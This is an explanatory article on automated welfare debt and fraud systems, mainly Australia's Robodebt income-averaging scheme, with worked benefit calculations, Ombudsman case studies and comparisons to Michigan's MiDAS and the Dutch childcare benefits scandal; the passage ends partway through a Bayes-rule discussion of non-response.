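# Automated welfare fraud detection: wrong assumptions, missing human review and mass false accusations

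## How benefit agencies use computers to look for fraud

Automated welfare fraud detection uses computers to find people who have received more in state benefits than the law allowed. Australian officials began comparing benefit files with tax files in 1991. In most systems, the computer picks out a case and an official then investigates it. Agencies in Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands treated the computer's output as much more than a reason to investigate, and together they wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money or of cheating.

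### Where overpayments come from

Most of the benefits involved are means-tested, so the amount depends on what claimants earn, what they own and who lives with them. Any of these can change in a week, and the agency often learns of the change only when the claimant reports it. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), Britain's Parliament has often targeted benefits at particular circumstances to make the money go further, and the resulting complex rules confuse both claimants and the officials who process their claims. In Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Welfare trends report* (2026) attributes 31% of the money overpaid in 2025-26 to misreported income, 24% to misreported households and 16% to misreported savings.

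Some benefits produce overpayments even when everybody follows the rules. Under Britain's former tax credits, officials settled what a family was due only at the end of the year, once they knew the family's circumstances for that year. A family whose circumstances had improved could by then have been paid too much. The tax authority did not count these overpayments as fraud or error, because they arose within the rules. They averaged 1.7% of spending between 2011-12 and 2018-19.

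An overpayment is a benefit payment larger than the law allowed, whatever the cause. For example, a shop worker on benefits might take extra shifts. If she reports the new wage at once but the office takes six weeks to enter it, she is overpaid but has done nothing wrong. If she reports her take-home pay where the form asks for pay before tax, she has made an honest error. If she hides the shifts to keep the benefit, she has committed fraud. The overpayment could be the same amount in all three cases. They differ in what she knew and intended, which a wage record does not show.

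British statistics also separate fraud from error. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) puts overpayments at 3.2% of benefit spending in the latest financial year: 2.2% from fraud, 0.6% from claimants' errors and 0.4% from officials' errors. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments from fraud at £6.8 billion and those from claimants' errors at £2.0 billion.

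The larger figure, £6.8 billion, includes suspected fraud that has not been proven. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), the staff who check the sampled claims need only suspect intent to record fraud, a much lower standard than a criminal court's. If a claimant sends no evidence and the department ends the claim, staff assume fraud and look again after four months. The department recently began removing that assumption for people who claimed Universal Credit again and then supplied the evidence. This change alone cut the previous year's fraud estimate by £130 million, a small part of the total. Treating missing evidence as fraud does more harm in an individual case than in a statistic, because the person is then billed.

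### The stages of a case

The fullest description of how a case proceeds is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). It describes how Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its Centrelink programme, handled cases before and after automating them. The report is a better guide to procedure than to accuracy. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the automated debts were accurate given the information DHS had, a view that did not last, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's inquiry. The stages below follow the older, manual process, with some British and American practice for comparison.

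1. Records matched. Data matching means comparing two sets of records about the same person to find differences. DHS sent the tax office the names, birth dates and past addresses of everyone who had received income support in a given year, and the tax office sent back the income that employers and the people themselves had reported. Staff intervene here mainly by writing the rules for what counts as a difference. DHS's rules, for example, ignored an employer's name that lacked only the words "Pty Ltd".

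2. Discrepancy found. The computer compares the two incomes and lists the gaps. DHS had roughly 300,000 likely overpayments a year on its list, and its officers investigated about 20,000 of those with the highest risk. An officer at this point can look for an innocent explanation in the file before anyone troubles the claimant.

3. Person contacted. The DHS officer sent a legal notice asking for payslips or similar documents. If the claimant did not supply them, the officer used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. A person doing this work can also explain the question, or notice that the claimant is ill or has moved house.

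4. Decision made. The officer entered the earnings for each fortnight into a debt calculator and decided whether there had been an overpayment. Guidelines allowed the officer to spread a yearly figure over the period only after trying "every possible means" of getting the real ones. Most of the judgement in a case belongs here, including any judgement about whether the claimant was dishonest.

5. Notice sent. A letter tells the claimant how much to repay. An official can check that the address is current and that the letter explains the sum, since nobody can dispute a figure without knowing where it came from.

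6. Money recovered. Agencies collect in instalments or pass the debt to private collectors. Michigan's went as far as taking people's wages and tax refunds. Officials can pause or drop recovery: the British department pursues every debt it lawfully can unless doing so would cause financial hardship or would not be cost-effective.

7. Appeal heard. A different official reviews the decision, and after that the claimant can go to a tribunal or a court. Reviewers can undo everything that came before, but only for people who appeal, and few do. When DHS piloted its new process in 2015, 45 people appealed, about 2%. Review officers changed or set aside seven of the first eight decisions they finished, mostly over slight miscalculations. Eight cases are too few to say how many of the other debts were wrong.

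Before an agency sends a decision notice, its staff are responsible for finding mistakes. After that, the claimant has to find them, with less information and usually less time. An agency that removes staff from the early stages saves their wages, but it also leaves claimants to discover when its records are misleading.

DHS automated the second stage because, it told the Ombudsman, it could not afford to investigate the other 280,000 or so discrepancies by hand. Britain has had a similar but less severe backlog with Carer's Allowance, a benefit for unpaid carers. The tax authority's wage data generates an alert when a recipient may have earned too much. Staff check income and allowable expenses, contact the carer by text, letter or phone, and then decide whether to stop the payment and recover money. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) reports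 that staff had investigated only about half of the available alerts each year since 2020-21. The British department responded by securing money for more staff.

### Three kinds of system

What goes wrong depends a good deal on which of these stages an agency gives to the computer.

The simplest kind of system calculates a debt using a fixed rule. Programmers write the rule, and the same inputs always give the same sum. One example is Robodebt, the popular name for a scheme that DHS ran in Australia from 2015 to November 2019. Services Australia, as the agency is now called, lists four official names for the scheme's successive phases, including the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI). The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights, and treated the result as their actual earnings in each fortnight unless they showed otherwise. The Royal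 Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that this method did not give accurate results or comply with social security law.

A rule can also issue a fraud finding, which is an official decision that a person deceived the agency on purpose. To do so, it has to draw a conclusion about the person's intent from a mismatch in the records. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used such a system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), between 2013 and 2015. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the 2008 recession, and it hired private firms to build software that would check eligibility and catch fraud. About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, a summary based largely on press reports. When some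 of them challenged the findings, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations.

With a learned model, software works out the formula from past cases whose outcomes are known, by finding which combinations of characteristics went with fraud or error. It then scores each new case, and staff start with the highest scores. Since May 2022 the British department has used a learned model to score requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, and a caseworker reviews those with high scores. The department found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. It also found that the model sent too many older claimants and non-UK nationals for review, according to the National Audit Office.

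The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which reached its height in the 2010s, also involved a learned model. The tax authority, which paid the benefit, used risk scores to choose which parents to examine and demanded full repayment from many of those it examined. The House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* concluded that the state had treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters and that its use of data had violated rights to privacy and equal treatment.

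A bad score should lead to nothing worse for an innocent person than an unnecessary check. Whether it does more harm depends on what officials do next, so the Dutch case is as much about the repayment rules as about the model. A bad rule for calculating debts costs people money directly, even if nobody makes a further mistake. Agencies also mix the methods. DHS ranked its discrepancies by risk before it calculated any debts, so calling a whole programme one kind of "algorithm" can be misleading.

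### Why a scheme built on arithmetic matters for AI safety

Robodebt used arithmetic, not machine learning. Anyone with the tax record could have reproduced its averages on a pocket calculator. A contributor to Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax policy site, describes the method as "a simple calculation". The Commonwealth Ombudsman observed in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017), published three months after the main report, that the debt calculation had stayed the same while the information going into it had changed.

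Robodebt is relevant to AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm. One problem in that field is that a machine can do harm by following wrong instructions exactly. Robodebt is a large, well-documented example, and its simplicity makes it more useful because nobody can blame a model too complicated to understand. Officials could read every step of the calculation, yet the scheme ran for more than four years. Being able to inspect a system therefore seems insufficient protection if the people who could inspect it don't, or if they do and carry on. Robodebt doesn't help explain other problems in the field, such as how a learned system might acquire goals that nobody wrote down.

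A specification is the written or coded statement of what a system must compute or achieve. Objective misspecification is a mismatch between the goal a system is built to pursue and the goal its owners should want or the law sets. A tester can catch an ordinary bug by comparing the software with its specification, but software that correctly follows a wrong specification will pass every such test. To find that kind of error, somebody has to compare the specification with the law, or with how people actually earn their money.

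The mismatch often comes from using a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. For example, average pay over a year can be a proxy for pay in one fortnight. This works well for a clerk on a steady salary but badly for a student who works only in the summer. Agencies also use proxies to judge their own performance. The British department measures its work against fraud and error mainly by estimated savings, which came to £2.0 billion in 2024-25 against a target of £1.7 billion. This measure is sensible as long as the overpayments are real, but a false overpayment would also look like a saving, at least until somebody corrected it.

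The usual safeguard is human review, which here means that an official with the information, time and authority to reach a different result examines the case. An official who sees only a score or cannot cancel a debt does not provide this review, even if their name is on the letter. A separate problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag. A caseworker who opens a file marked "high risk" may take an unexplained bank deposit for hidden wages, but overlook the same deposit in an unmarked file. Automation bias also needs a different remedy, because officials who are given more time and power to overrule the computer may still defer to it.

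## How averaging annual income produced false debts in Australia

Unemployment and student benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt instead used the person's average fortnightly earnings over a year, or over the period an employer reported for the job. The average often differs from actual fortnightly earnings for people who move in and out of work. The shape of the income test then determines the size of the error in the debt and whether the debt is too high or too low.

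### The fortnightly income test

From July 2010, the Social Security Act 1991 tested income fortnight by fortnight, as Murphy (2021) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment approving a settlement for Robodebt's victims. Somebody with irregular hours could qualify for a different amount each fortnight, so recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight for Centrelink to pay the right amount.

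The period is so short because the payments exist to support people when they need it, according to the royal commission's overview of the scheme, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces. A person who earns little or nothing in a given fortnight should therefore get help then. Terry Dwyer, a former senior adviser in the prime minister's department, wrote that people might starve if they had to wait a year to learn what they were entitled to. He was commenting on an Austaxpolicy article by Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University.

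Yearly income can be a reasonable basis for some benefits. Another reader replied to Dwyer that Australia's Family Tax Benefit already uses it, with families estimating their income for the year and the government settling the difference afterwards. Parliament had chosen a different basis for the benefits that Robodebt examined.

The fortnightly test has a free area, which is the amount a person can earn without losing any benefit. Above that amount, the benefit falls by a set number of cents for each extra dollar earned, called the taper, until it reaches zero at the cut-out point. In late 2016, a single adult without children could receive up to $528.70 a fortnight from Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment benefit. The free area was $104. Each dollar earned between $104 and $254 reduced the benefit by 50 cents, and each dollar above $254 reduced it by 60 cents, so the benefit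 reached zero at about $1,010. The government changed these amounts over time and set different ones for students, so a debt for 2011-12 would be calculated with different figures.

Let R(y) be the reduction in benefit for somebody who earns y dollars in a fortnight. At the 2016 rates:

- R(y) = 0, if y is $104 or less
- R(y) = 0.50 × (y − 104), if y is between $104 and $254
- R(y) = 75 + 0.60 × (y − 254), if y is above $254, up to a maximum of $528.70

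| Earnings in the fortnight | Reduction | Benefit left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $0 | $528.70 |
| $200 | $48.00 | $480.70 |
| $400 | $162.60 | $366.10 |
| $1,000 | $522.60 | $6.10 |
| $2,000 | $528.70 | $0 |

### What Robodebt calculated

Employers told the tax office how much they had paid each worker and over what period. They could state the period as loosely as the whole financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June, and often did so even for people who had worked for only part of it. If Y is the income an employer reported and n is the number of fortnights in the stated period, Robodebt's figure for each fortnight was:

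A = Y ÷ n

For a full year, n is 26. According to the overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the system's basic premise was to divide income evenly, though it also had some rules meant to allow for people's varied circumstances. Michigan's MiDAS system made a similar calculation.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, DHS then compared the average with the income the person had reported for the same fortnight. If the average was higher, DHS inferred that the person had under-reported their income. Unless the person could show otherwise, DHS demanded repayment of the benefits they would not have been entitled to if they had earned the extra income.

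A little algebra shows how large the mistake could be. Suppose a person reported earning r in some fortnight and really earned y. They received $528.70 − R(r) and should have received $528.70 − R(y), so they owe the difference, R(y) − R(r). Robodebt put the average in place of the real earnings and billed R(A) − R(r). Subtract the correct debt from the billed one and r cancels out. If B is the set of fortnights the person spent on benefit, then:

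Error in the debt = the sum over B of [R(A) − R(y)]

A positive total means DHS asked for too much. The error doesn't depend on what the person reported, so two people with the same earnings would face the same overcharge even if one had declared every shift and the other none.

### When the average is too high, and when it is too low

For example, a receptionist might earn $2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then lose her job. She spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit and correctly reports earning nothing, so she owes nothing. But if her employer gave the whole year as her period of employment, averaging would spread her $26,000 in earnings over 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. An income of $1,000 reduces the fortnightly benefit by $522.60, or $6,793.80 over 13 fortnights. DHS would therefore ask her to return all but $79.30 of the $6,873.10 she received.

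If her employer had said on its return that she left in December, n would be 13. All $26,000 would then fall in fortnights when she claimed nothing, and she would have no debt instead of one of nearly $6,800.

Deanna Amato, who brought a test case against the government in 2019, had a similar history. Austaxpolicy reports that she worked full-time for the first six months of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy, a student benefit. DHS averaged her wages over the whole year. She told the royal commission that the mistake was "really obvious".

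Averaging can also favour the claimant. Suppose a waiter who is on benefit all year earns $400 every second fortnight and nothing in between. His benefit should fall by $162.60 in each of the 13 fortnights he works, or $2,113.80 over the year. Averaging treats him as earning $200 every fortnight, which reduces his benefit by $48 in each of 26 fortnights, or $1,248. If he reported none of his shifts, DHS would recover $865.80 less than he owes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that averaging produced a more favourable result for some people.

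If the waiter reported every shift, he owes nothing, and the averaged figures suggest that DHS paid him too little over the year. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission describes a separate comparison for each fortnight, and in the 13 fortnights when he didn't work, the average of $200 is higher than the zero he reported. If DHS didn't offset these fortnights against those in which the average was lower than the income he reported, it would bill him 13 times $48, or $624. In that case the formula above understates the harm to people who reported honestly.

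The error is largest when earnings are concentrated in a few fortnights. Suppose an electrician finds work only during maintenance shutdowns and earns $5,200 in each of five fortnights. She stays nominally on benefit all year, but her payment falls to nil while she works. The correct reduction is five full payments, or $2,643.50. Averaging instead gives her an income of $1,000 every fortnight, the same as the receptionist's, and cuts all 26 payments by $522.60. The total reduction is then $13,587.60, which is $10,944.10 too much.

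Averaging tended to inflate the debts of people with irregular earnings, but irregular earnings alone are not enough to cause this. Below the cut-out, each extra dollar of earnings reduces the benefit by nothing at first, then by 50 cents, then by 60 cents. Spreading the waiter's pay evenly therefore moves some of it into fortnights where it reduces his benefit by less. Above the cut-out, extra earnings cause no further reduction because no benefit remains. Most of the electrician's pay is in this range, and averaging moves it into fortnights where it does reduce her benefit.

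The receptionist's wages should not have counted, since she earned them before she claimed. Higher wages made the error larger. At the 2016 rates, anyone who earned more than about $26,300 in a year had an average above the cut-out. Averaging over the full year then reduced their benefit to zero for every fortnight they had claimed, even if they had claimed for only a few weeks between jobs. People who earned a reasonable wage for part of the year and needed help in another part therefore stood to lose most, along with those who earned a lot in a few short bursts.

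All three examples leave out Working Credit and, for students, the Income Bank. Both schemes let people build up credit in fortnights when they earn little and use it to keep more of their benefit when they earn more. The receptionist's correct debt is already zero, so Working Credit would not change it. The waiter would really owe less, because he would build up credit in the fortnights he didn't work. Averaging his income to $200 every fortnight would leave no such fortnights, so his averaged debt would not fall in the same way and the apparent advantage of averaging would shrink. The electrician earns about five times the cut-out when she works, so only a very large credit would help her.

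Averaging gives the correct benefit if the person earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period. It is also correct for people whose pay varied if they were on benefit throughout and their fortnightly income stayed within a range where each extra dollar reduces the benefit by the same amount. For example, someone who alternates between $300 and $500 a fortnight loses the same benefit over the year as someone who earns $400 every fortnight, because each dollar above $254 reduces the benefit by 60 cents. Likewise, a person who never earns more than $104 a fortnight owes nothing under either method.

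Before Robodebt, when officers averaged a recipient's income, the recipient had often agreed that the figure reflected their real income. LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, quotes the royal commission as saying that other information at that time gave "some assurance that it would give a reliable answer". Robodebt still averaged income but no longer required that assurance. The Federal Court later declared debts invalid where DHS had relied on averaged tax data alone.

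### How rare steady earnings were

For the royal commission, Whiteford tested the assumption that recipients had steady earnings, using data on people who received benefits between 2010-11 and 2018-19. The data came from the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefit policy and law. About 91% of the people whose cases DHS reviewed between 2016 and 2019 had received the payments he studied. Among recipients with any income, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income across the financial year, compared with around 5% on Newstart and Austudy and between 5% and 10% on parenting payments, according to his article in Austaxpolicy.

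Of the people with variable income, more than 90% had periods when their income was over $100 a fortnight away from their own average, and more than 80% had periods when it was over $200 away. The free area was only $104, so a difference of $200 would often put a person on a different part of the income test.

Many people also received benefits for only part of the year. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015-16, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point that year, and the other payments had similar turnover. Averaging was a particular problem for students because the Australian academic year starts near the middle of the tax year. A student who left a full-time job to start a course would have the same pattern of earnings as the receptionist without doing anything unusual.

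Whiteford's figures show that the assumption behind the calculation was false for nearly everyone it was applied to who had any income. They don't show that more than 90% of the debts were wrong, because they describe earnings rather than debts. A person with variable pay may really owe something and, like the waiter, may owe more than the average implies. The figures also suggest where many false debts came from. Only 20% to 40% of people on Newstart or Youth Allowance had earnings while they were receiving the benefit. For the rest, unless they were hiding work, any debt based on averaging came from wages earned at some other time.

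The way DHS found its cases probably made this worse. People don't declare wages to Centrelink for months when they aren't claiming, so the receptionist's tax and benefit records would show a $26,000 gap even with no overpayment. People who had worked before or after a spell on benefit were therefore likely to appear on the list of discrepancies, and averaging was also most likely to inflate their debts.

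All of this could have been known from data available at the time. In 2014, nearly 40% of casual workers did not work the same hours each week, and about 53% had pay that varied between pay periods, according to official figures cited by Whiteford. These figures had hardly changed since 2008. Murphy wrote that it should have been obvious to the senior public servants in charge, and to the ministers responsible at different points, that many recipients don't earn a constant income.

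By Whiteford's count, Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual jobs. Working Credit and the Income Bank were among the results. Recipients who took shifts as they became available would have the irregular income that averaging gets wrong. Whiteford concluded that averaging was completely inconsistent with the policy of encouraging such work.

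This makes the method hard to defend as a rough but reasonable reading of the law. Even experts had trouble believing that DHS meant to use it. Whiteford, writing about averaging in 2017, thought Centrelink could not possibly have done this, and Dwyer had assumed it was a programmer's mistake. The overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* points out that to make averaging lawful, Parliament would have had to retroactively change the rules for benefits people had received years earlier.

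### What happened when DHS used real earnings

By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the Online Compliance Intervention. Many of them had never replied to letters from DHS. Others had confirmed a correct yearly income total online without knowing that DHS would average it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman followed six people whose debts DHS later reassessed, in most cases after they had supplied payslips or other details of their earnings.

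| Person | Circumstances | First debt | After reassessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ms H | Left a job in November, but tax records showed a full year | $5,874.53 | $0 |
| Ms C | Studied and worked casually for several employers | $4,386.09 | $507.55 |
| Mr S | Casual security guard who said he claimed only when out of work | $3,777.43 | $0 |
| Ms G | Had moved house several times and missed the letters | $2,914.20 | $610.07 |
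| Ms D | Worked casually for three employers | $2,203.24 | $332.21 |
| Ms B | Spent six weeks on benefit, then started a full-time job | $1,441.64 | $267.51 |

Together the six debts fell from $20,597.13 to $1,717.34, a drop of about 92%. All six people had complained, and the Ombudsman chose their cases to illustrate particular problems, so the drop for everyone else may have been much smaller. Four of the six still owed something after reassessment, which is consistent with the algebra showing that averaging can exaggerate a real debt as well as create a false one.

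A proper estimate of the errors from averaging would have required calculating both the averaged debt and the correct debt for a sample of ordinary cases. The Ombudsman asked DHS whether it had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low. DHS had not, so it could not say how often averaging was wrong or by how much, even though it had already used the method on tens of thousands of people. The Ombudsman suggested testing a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had never responded.

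### Faults in the data

Some errors had nothing to do with averaging. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes a passage in which the royal commission distinguishes debts raised on "incorrect data" from those raised on "incorrectly applied data". The receptionist's debt is the second kind, because her yearly income is right and only its division among the fortnights is wrong. DHS also launched the online system hastily, before properly evaluating its trials and with several known problems unresolved, some of which corrupted the income figures.

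The system sometimes failed to match an employer's name in the tax records with the name in a person's Centrelink file, and counted the same earnings twice. The names may differ because a business can trade under one name and file tax returns under another. Suppose a barista on benefit earns a steady $400 a fortnight and reports it under the café's name, while the tax office records the wages under the name of the company that owns the café. If the system treats these as two jobs, it counts her income as $800 and increases the reduction in her benefit from $162.60 to $402.60. This creates a false debt of $240 a fortnight, or $6,240 over a year, even though averaging should not have caused an error because her pay was steady.

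*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* lists other faults in its overview. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, which could make honest claimants look as though they had concealed it. It also mishandled certain allowances and payments. People trying to correct the record could have trouble uploading evidence, and the whole platform sometimes went down.

Wrong employment dates were particularly damaging because the system used them to calculate the average. According to the tax records, Ms H had worked at one business for all of 2010-11, so the system spread her wages across the year. She had actually left in November 2010, when she moved away, and she told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that she had informed Centrelink of this when she claimed Newstart after the move. The business had since changed hands several times, and she could not get payslips from it. She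 sent bank statements and her employment contract instead, but a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. The Ombudsman recommended that when people said they had left a job, DHS check its own files to see whether they had reported it at the time.

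## How Robodebt removed the caseworker and treated silence as proof

DHS already had the evidence that would have cleared Ms H. Centrelink had contacted her former employer on 6 December 2010 and confirmed that she had left on 26 November. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this confirmation on her record. When she asked in late 2016 whether DHS could contact the employer, staff told her that this was her responsibility and she should complain to the tax office about the wrong dates. DHS reduced her debt to zero only in January 2017, after a debt collector had demanded the full amount.

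Before 2015, an officer would check a recipient's file, and ask the employer if necessary, before deciding whether the recipient owed anything. The Department of Human Services stopped asking employers in 2015. In 2016 it moved most cases to software, which billed people without an officer looking at their files.

### The procedure before and after

| Step | Before 2015 | Under the OCI |
| --- | --- | --- |
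| Choosing cases | The 20,000 or so discrepancies a year with the highest risk | All the discrepancies that remained |
| Checking the file | An officer looked for an explanation | No officer looked unless the person's reply caused a problem |
| Asking the person | A legal notice demanded payslips or other documents | A letter asked the person to "confirm" their income online within 21 days |
| If no usable answer came | The officer demanded payroll records from the employer | The system averaged the income in the tax record |
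| Deciding | The officer entered each fortnight's earnings in a calculator | The system calculated the debt |
| Adding a 10% penalty | The officer had to be satisfied that the person had withheld or misstated income without a reasonable excuse | The system added it unless the person had reported "personal factors" |
| Sending the bill | DHS billed the person after the officer's decision | The system produced and sent the notice |

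The fourth row shows the most important change. DHS's old guidelines treated averaging as a last resort. They warned that averaging over 12 months would give the wrong result for someone who had worked for part of the year, and that DHS needed evidence for any debt it claimed. Under the OCI, DHS used averaging straight after an unanswered letter and a reminder. According to the royal commission's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the biggest departure from past practice was that DHS could now act on the tax data without confirmation from the employer or the recipient.

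DHS still had the legal power to demand payroll records but chose to stop using it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's staff later called this choice fundamental to the system's efficiency and scale, because getting records from employers took officers' time. Officers had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year. DHS expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016-17, some 39 times as many, and at its peak the OCI sent about 20,000 letters a week, each starting a case.

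People also had no legal duty to answer the new OCI letters. A current recipient who ignored one of the old notices could lose their payments, and a former recipient could in theory go to prison for up to 12 months. The OCI letters used phrases such as "You need to tell us", but DHS had not issued them under any of its powers to demand information. DHS still billed people who didn't reply, as if their silence proved they owed the money.

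### What staff could do in each phase

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an account of the inquiries into public servants' conduct, dates the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019. DHS ran pilots earlier in 2015, first with 1,000 people who had debts for 2010-11 and then with 1,600 drawn from several risk categories. Staff did the calculations themselves, before or during a phone call with the recipient. Only 40% of the people who received a letter got in touch, and half of those chose to use the tax office's figures. So in about four out of five cases, DHS was left with income figures that nobody had broken down by fortnight. Not all of these cases produced a debt, since only about 70% of the pilot's cases did. The royal commission still found the results alarming, and calculated that 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate,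 in a passage reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

The first full phase, the PAYG Manual Intervention Process, began on 1 July 2015 and covered 100,000 discrepancies. PAYG, or "pay as you go", is the Australian system for taxing wages. Compliance officers still handled every case. When people rang, an officer could listen to their explanation, help them work out what they had earned and enter the correct figures. But officers no longer asked employers for records. If somebody didn't ring within 21 days, or gave incomplete information, the officer averaged the tax data and calculated the debt by hand.

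DHS was therefore treating silence as proof a year before it had the software to do so automatically. Officers in this phase had the skill to find the right answer, but DHS had taken away their main way of getting the information in cases where the person didn't reply, so those cases had in effect already lost human review.

The OCI began in July 2016 with about 1,000 cases and expanded in September. The system sent a letter to the person's last known address or their account on myGov, the government's online portal. It sent a reminder after 14 days. If the person still hadn't gone online by the new deadline, it averaged their income, calculated any debt and sent the bill. If they did go online, it compared their answers with preset limits on what DHS considered reasonable. An answer outside the limits went to a compliance officer, who could correct the problem and return the case to the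 system or assess the evidence by hand. Officers could also reassess a debt when someone sent new information, and review officers could overturn it on appeal.

Officers did all of this work only after the person did something first. Murray and colleagues report that the royal commission found "no meaningful human intervention" when the OCI calculated debts and told people about them. This is consistent with the Ombudsman's description of officers correcting errors and reassessing debts, because much of that work came after the bill. Auto-adjudication means that a computer issues a legally effective decision with no official deciding the case. Australian social security law allowed DHS to make decisions by computer, so the absence of an official was not the whole legal problem, but it meant that nobody was in a position to notice an absurd result. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls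 for automated decision-making review body*, the commission called the system "extremely rigid" because the coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them.

DHS redesigned the process in February 2017 and called it Employment Income Confirmation. It sent the first letter and first reminder by registered post, gave people 28 days to respond from when the letter arrived, and had staff try to phone those who ignored a second reminder. An officer now took over if the person disputed the employer, the dates or the amount, had certain kinds of unusual income, or had no payslips or bank statements. DHS also told the Ombudsman that if someone didn't respond, it would not send their debt to a collector until it was satisfied that they had received the notice and were ignoring it.

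These changes gave staff a much larger part in the process, but DHS still applied the tax data if a person did not respond or did not accept the provisional result within 14 days. Its new data-matching rules, published in April 2017, no longer mentioned asking employers when a recipient could not supply the information. They also required a recipient's information to be "sufficient", where the 2004 rules had required it to be "complete and accurate", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter from a 2017 Senate inquiry. The lower standard made it easier for recipients to satisfy DHS, but it also suggests that DHS had become less concerned with establishing the true figure. After the redesign, people who had accepted a provisional result could no longer go back online and change it.

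The last phase was Check and Update Past Income. By then DHS had brought in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries, because the online system could not run without them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported significant progress on the eight recommendations of its 2017 report, including that DHS use its powers to get records for people who had genuinely tried and failed to get them. Staff could therefore do more for people who asked for help. DHS had told the Ombudsman in 2018 that it used averaging only when a person had not taken the opportunity to provide information. This was the same default it had adopted in 2015. The default lasted until 19 November 2019, when the responsible minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts based solely on tax data.

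### How the burden of proof moved

Robodebt shifted the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence that settles a disputed matter, from DHS to current and former recipients. Unlike DHS, they had no legal powers to help them obtain that evidence.

They first had to know that DHS was asking. Many had not received a benefit for years and had no reason to update their address with Centrelink. Ms B's letters went to her parents' home, where she had not lived for years, while she was overseas. Ms G had set up her myGov account only for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found the letters there after a debt collector texted her. She received the debt notice a few days before giving birth. She emailed DHS in November 2016 to ask for an explanation, and an officer tried once to call her back. The system sent her debt to a collection agency on 2 December anyway.

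Until 20 January 2017, the first letter did not include the compliance team's phone number. The royal commission found that DHS staff had left it out on purpose, after taking advice on "behavioural insights", to make people respond online. The letter also asked people to confirm their income without explaining that DHS might average it. Mr S, the security guard, checked the yearly total, saw that it was correct and accepted it. DHS then billed him for money he did not owe.

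People who understood what DHS wanted needed records that could be six years old. DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, and the tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for two years. Some employers had closed or refused to help. Some recipients had left on bad terms or did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. DHS had always accepted bank statements when people could not get payslips, but several complainants told the Ombudsman that staff had refused to accept the statements. Banks could also charge for old statements.

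People had to defend themselves against the 10% penalty, officially a "recovery fee", before the online form told them that they had a debt. The form asked whether any "personal factors" had affected their ability to declare their income correctly. A person who believed that they had reported everything would naturally answer no. The system added the penalty if they answered no or never replied. The receptionist in the earlier example, who had reported correctly and owed nothing, could have received a bill for $6,793.80 plus a penalty of $679.38.

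The law allowed the penalty only if a person had refused or failed to provide information, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information, and had no reasonable excuse. DHS's lawyers seem to have assumed that anyone with a debt produced by averaging must have failed to report a change in income, which the royal commission called "an extraordinary assumption". The reasoning is circular because it uses a doubtful debt as evidence of the misconduct that would justify increasing it. The Ombudsman's 2017 report is inconsistent about whether the February redesign ended the automatic penalty for people who never replied. It describes the practice as over in one place, but in another the Ombudsman expects DHS to continue it when someone has not answered a request for an excuse.

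DHS could collect the money without the debtor's cooperation. It could withhold up to 15% of a current recipient's payments. It could take former recipients' tax refunds, wages or bank savings by sending a garnishee notice, which orders a third party to hand over money it owes the debtor or holds for them. The system generated the vast majority of these notices automatically, according to Self Employed Australia's extracts. DHS could also hire private debt collectors, charge interest or stop a debtor from leaving the country. Ms C, who had been studying and working casually, agreed to pay $500 at once and $80 a week after a collector demanded $4,386.09. She owed only $507.55. She told the minister that she had lost her job because of the stress and had had suicidal thoughts.

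DHS kept people it had recorded as vulnerable out of the fully automated process and asked them to phone instead. But it identified most of them by flags designed for deciding whether jobseekers could meet their obligations to look for work. Ms C had no flag, and somebody who became ill after leaving benefits might not have one either.

### What a missing reply can show

Someone who has hidden wages has a reason to ignore a letter about them, so silence might be some evidence of a debt. How much depends on how often innocent people also fail to reply. If "owes" means that a person owes DHS money, Bayes' rule gives:

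Odds of owing after silence = odds of owing before × P(silent, if owes) ÷ P(silent, if owes nothing)

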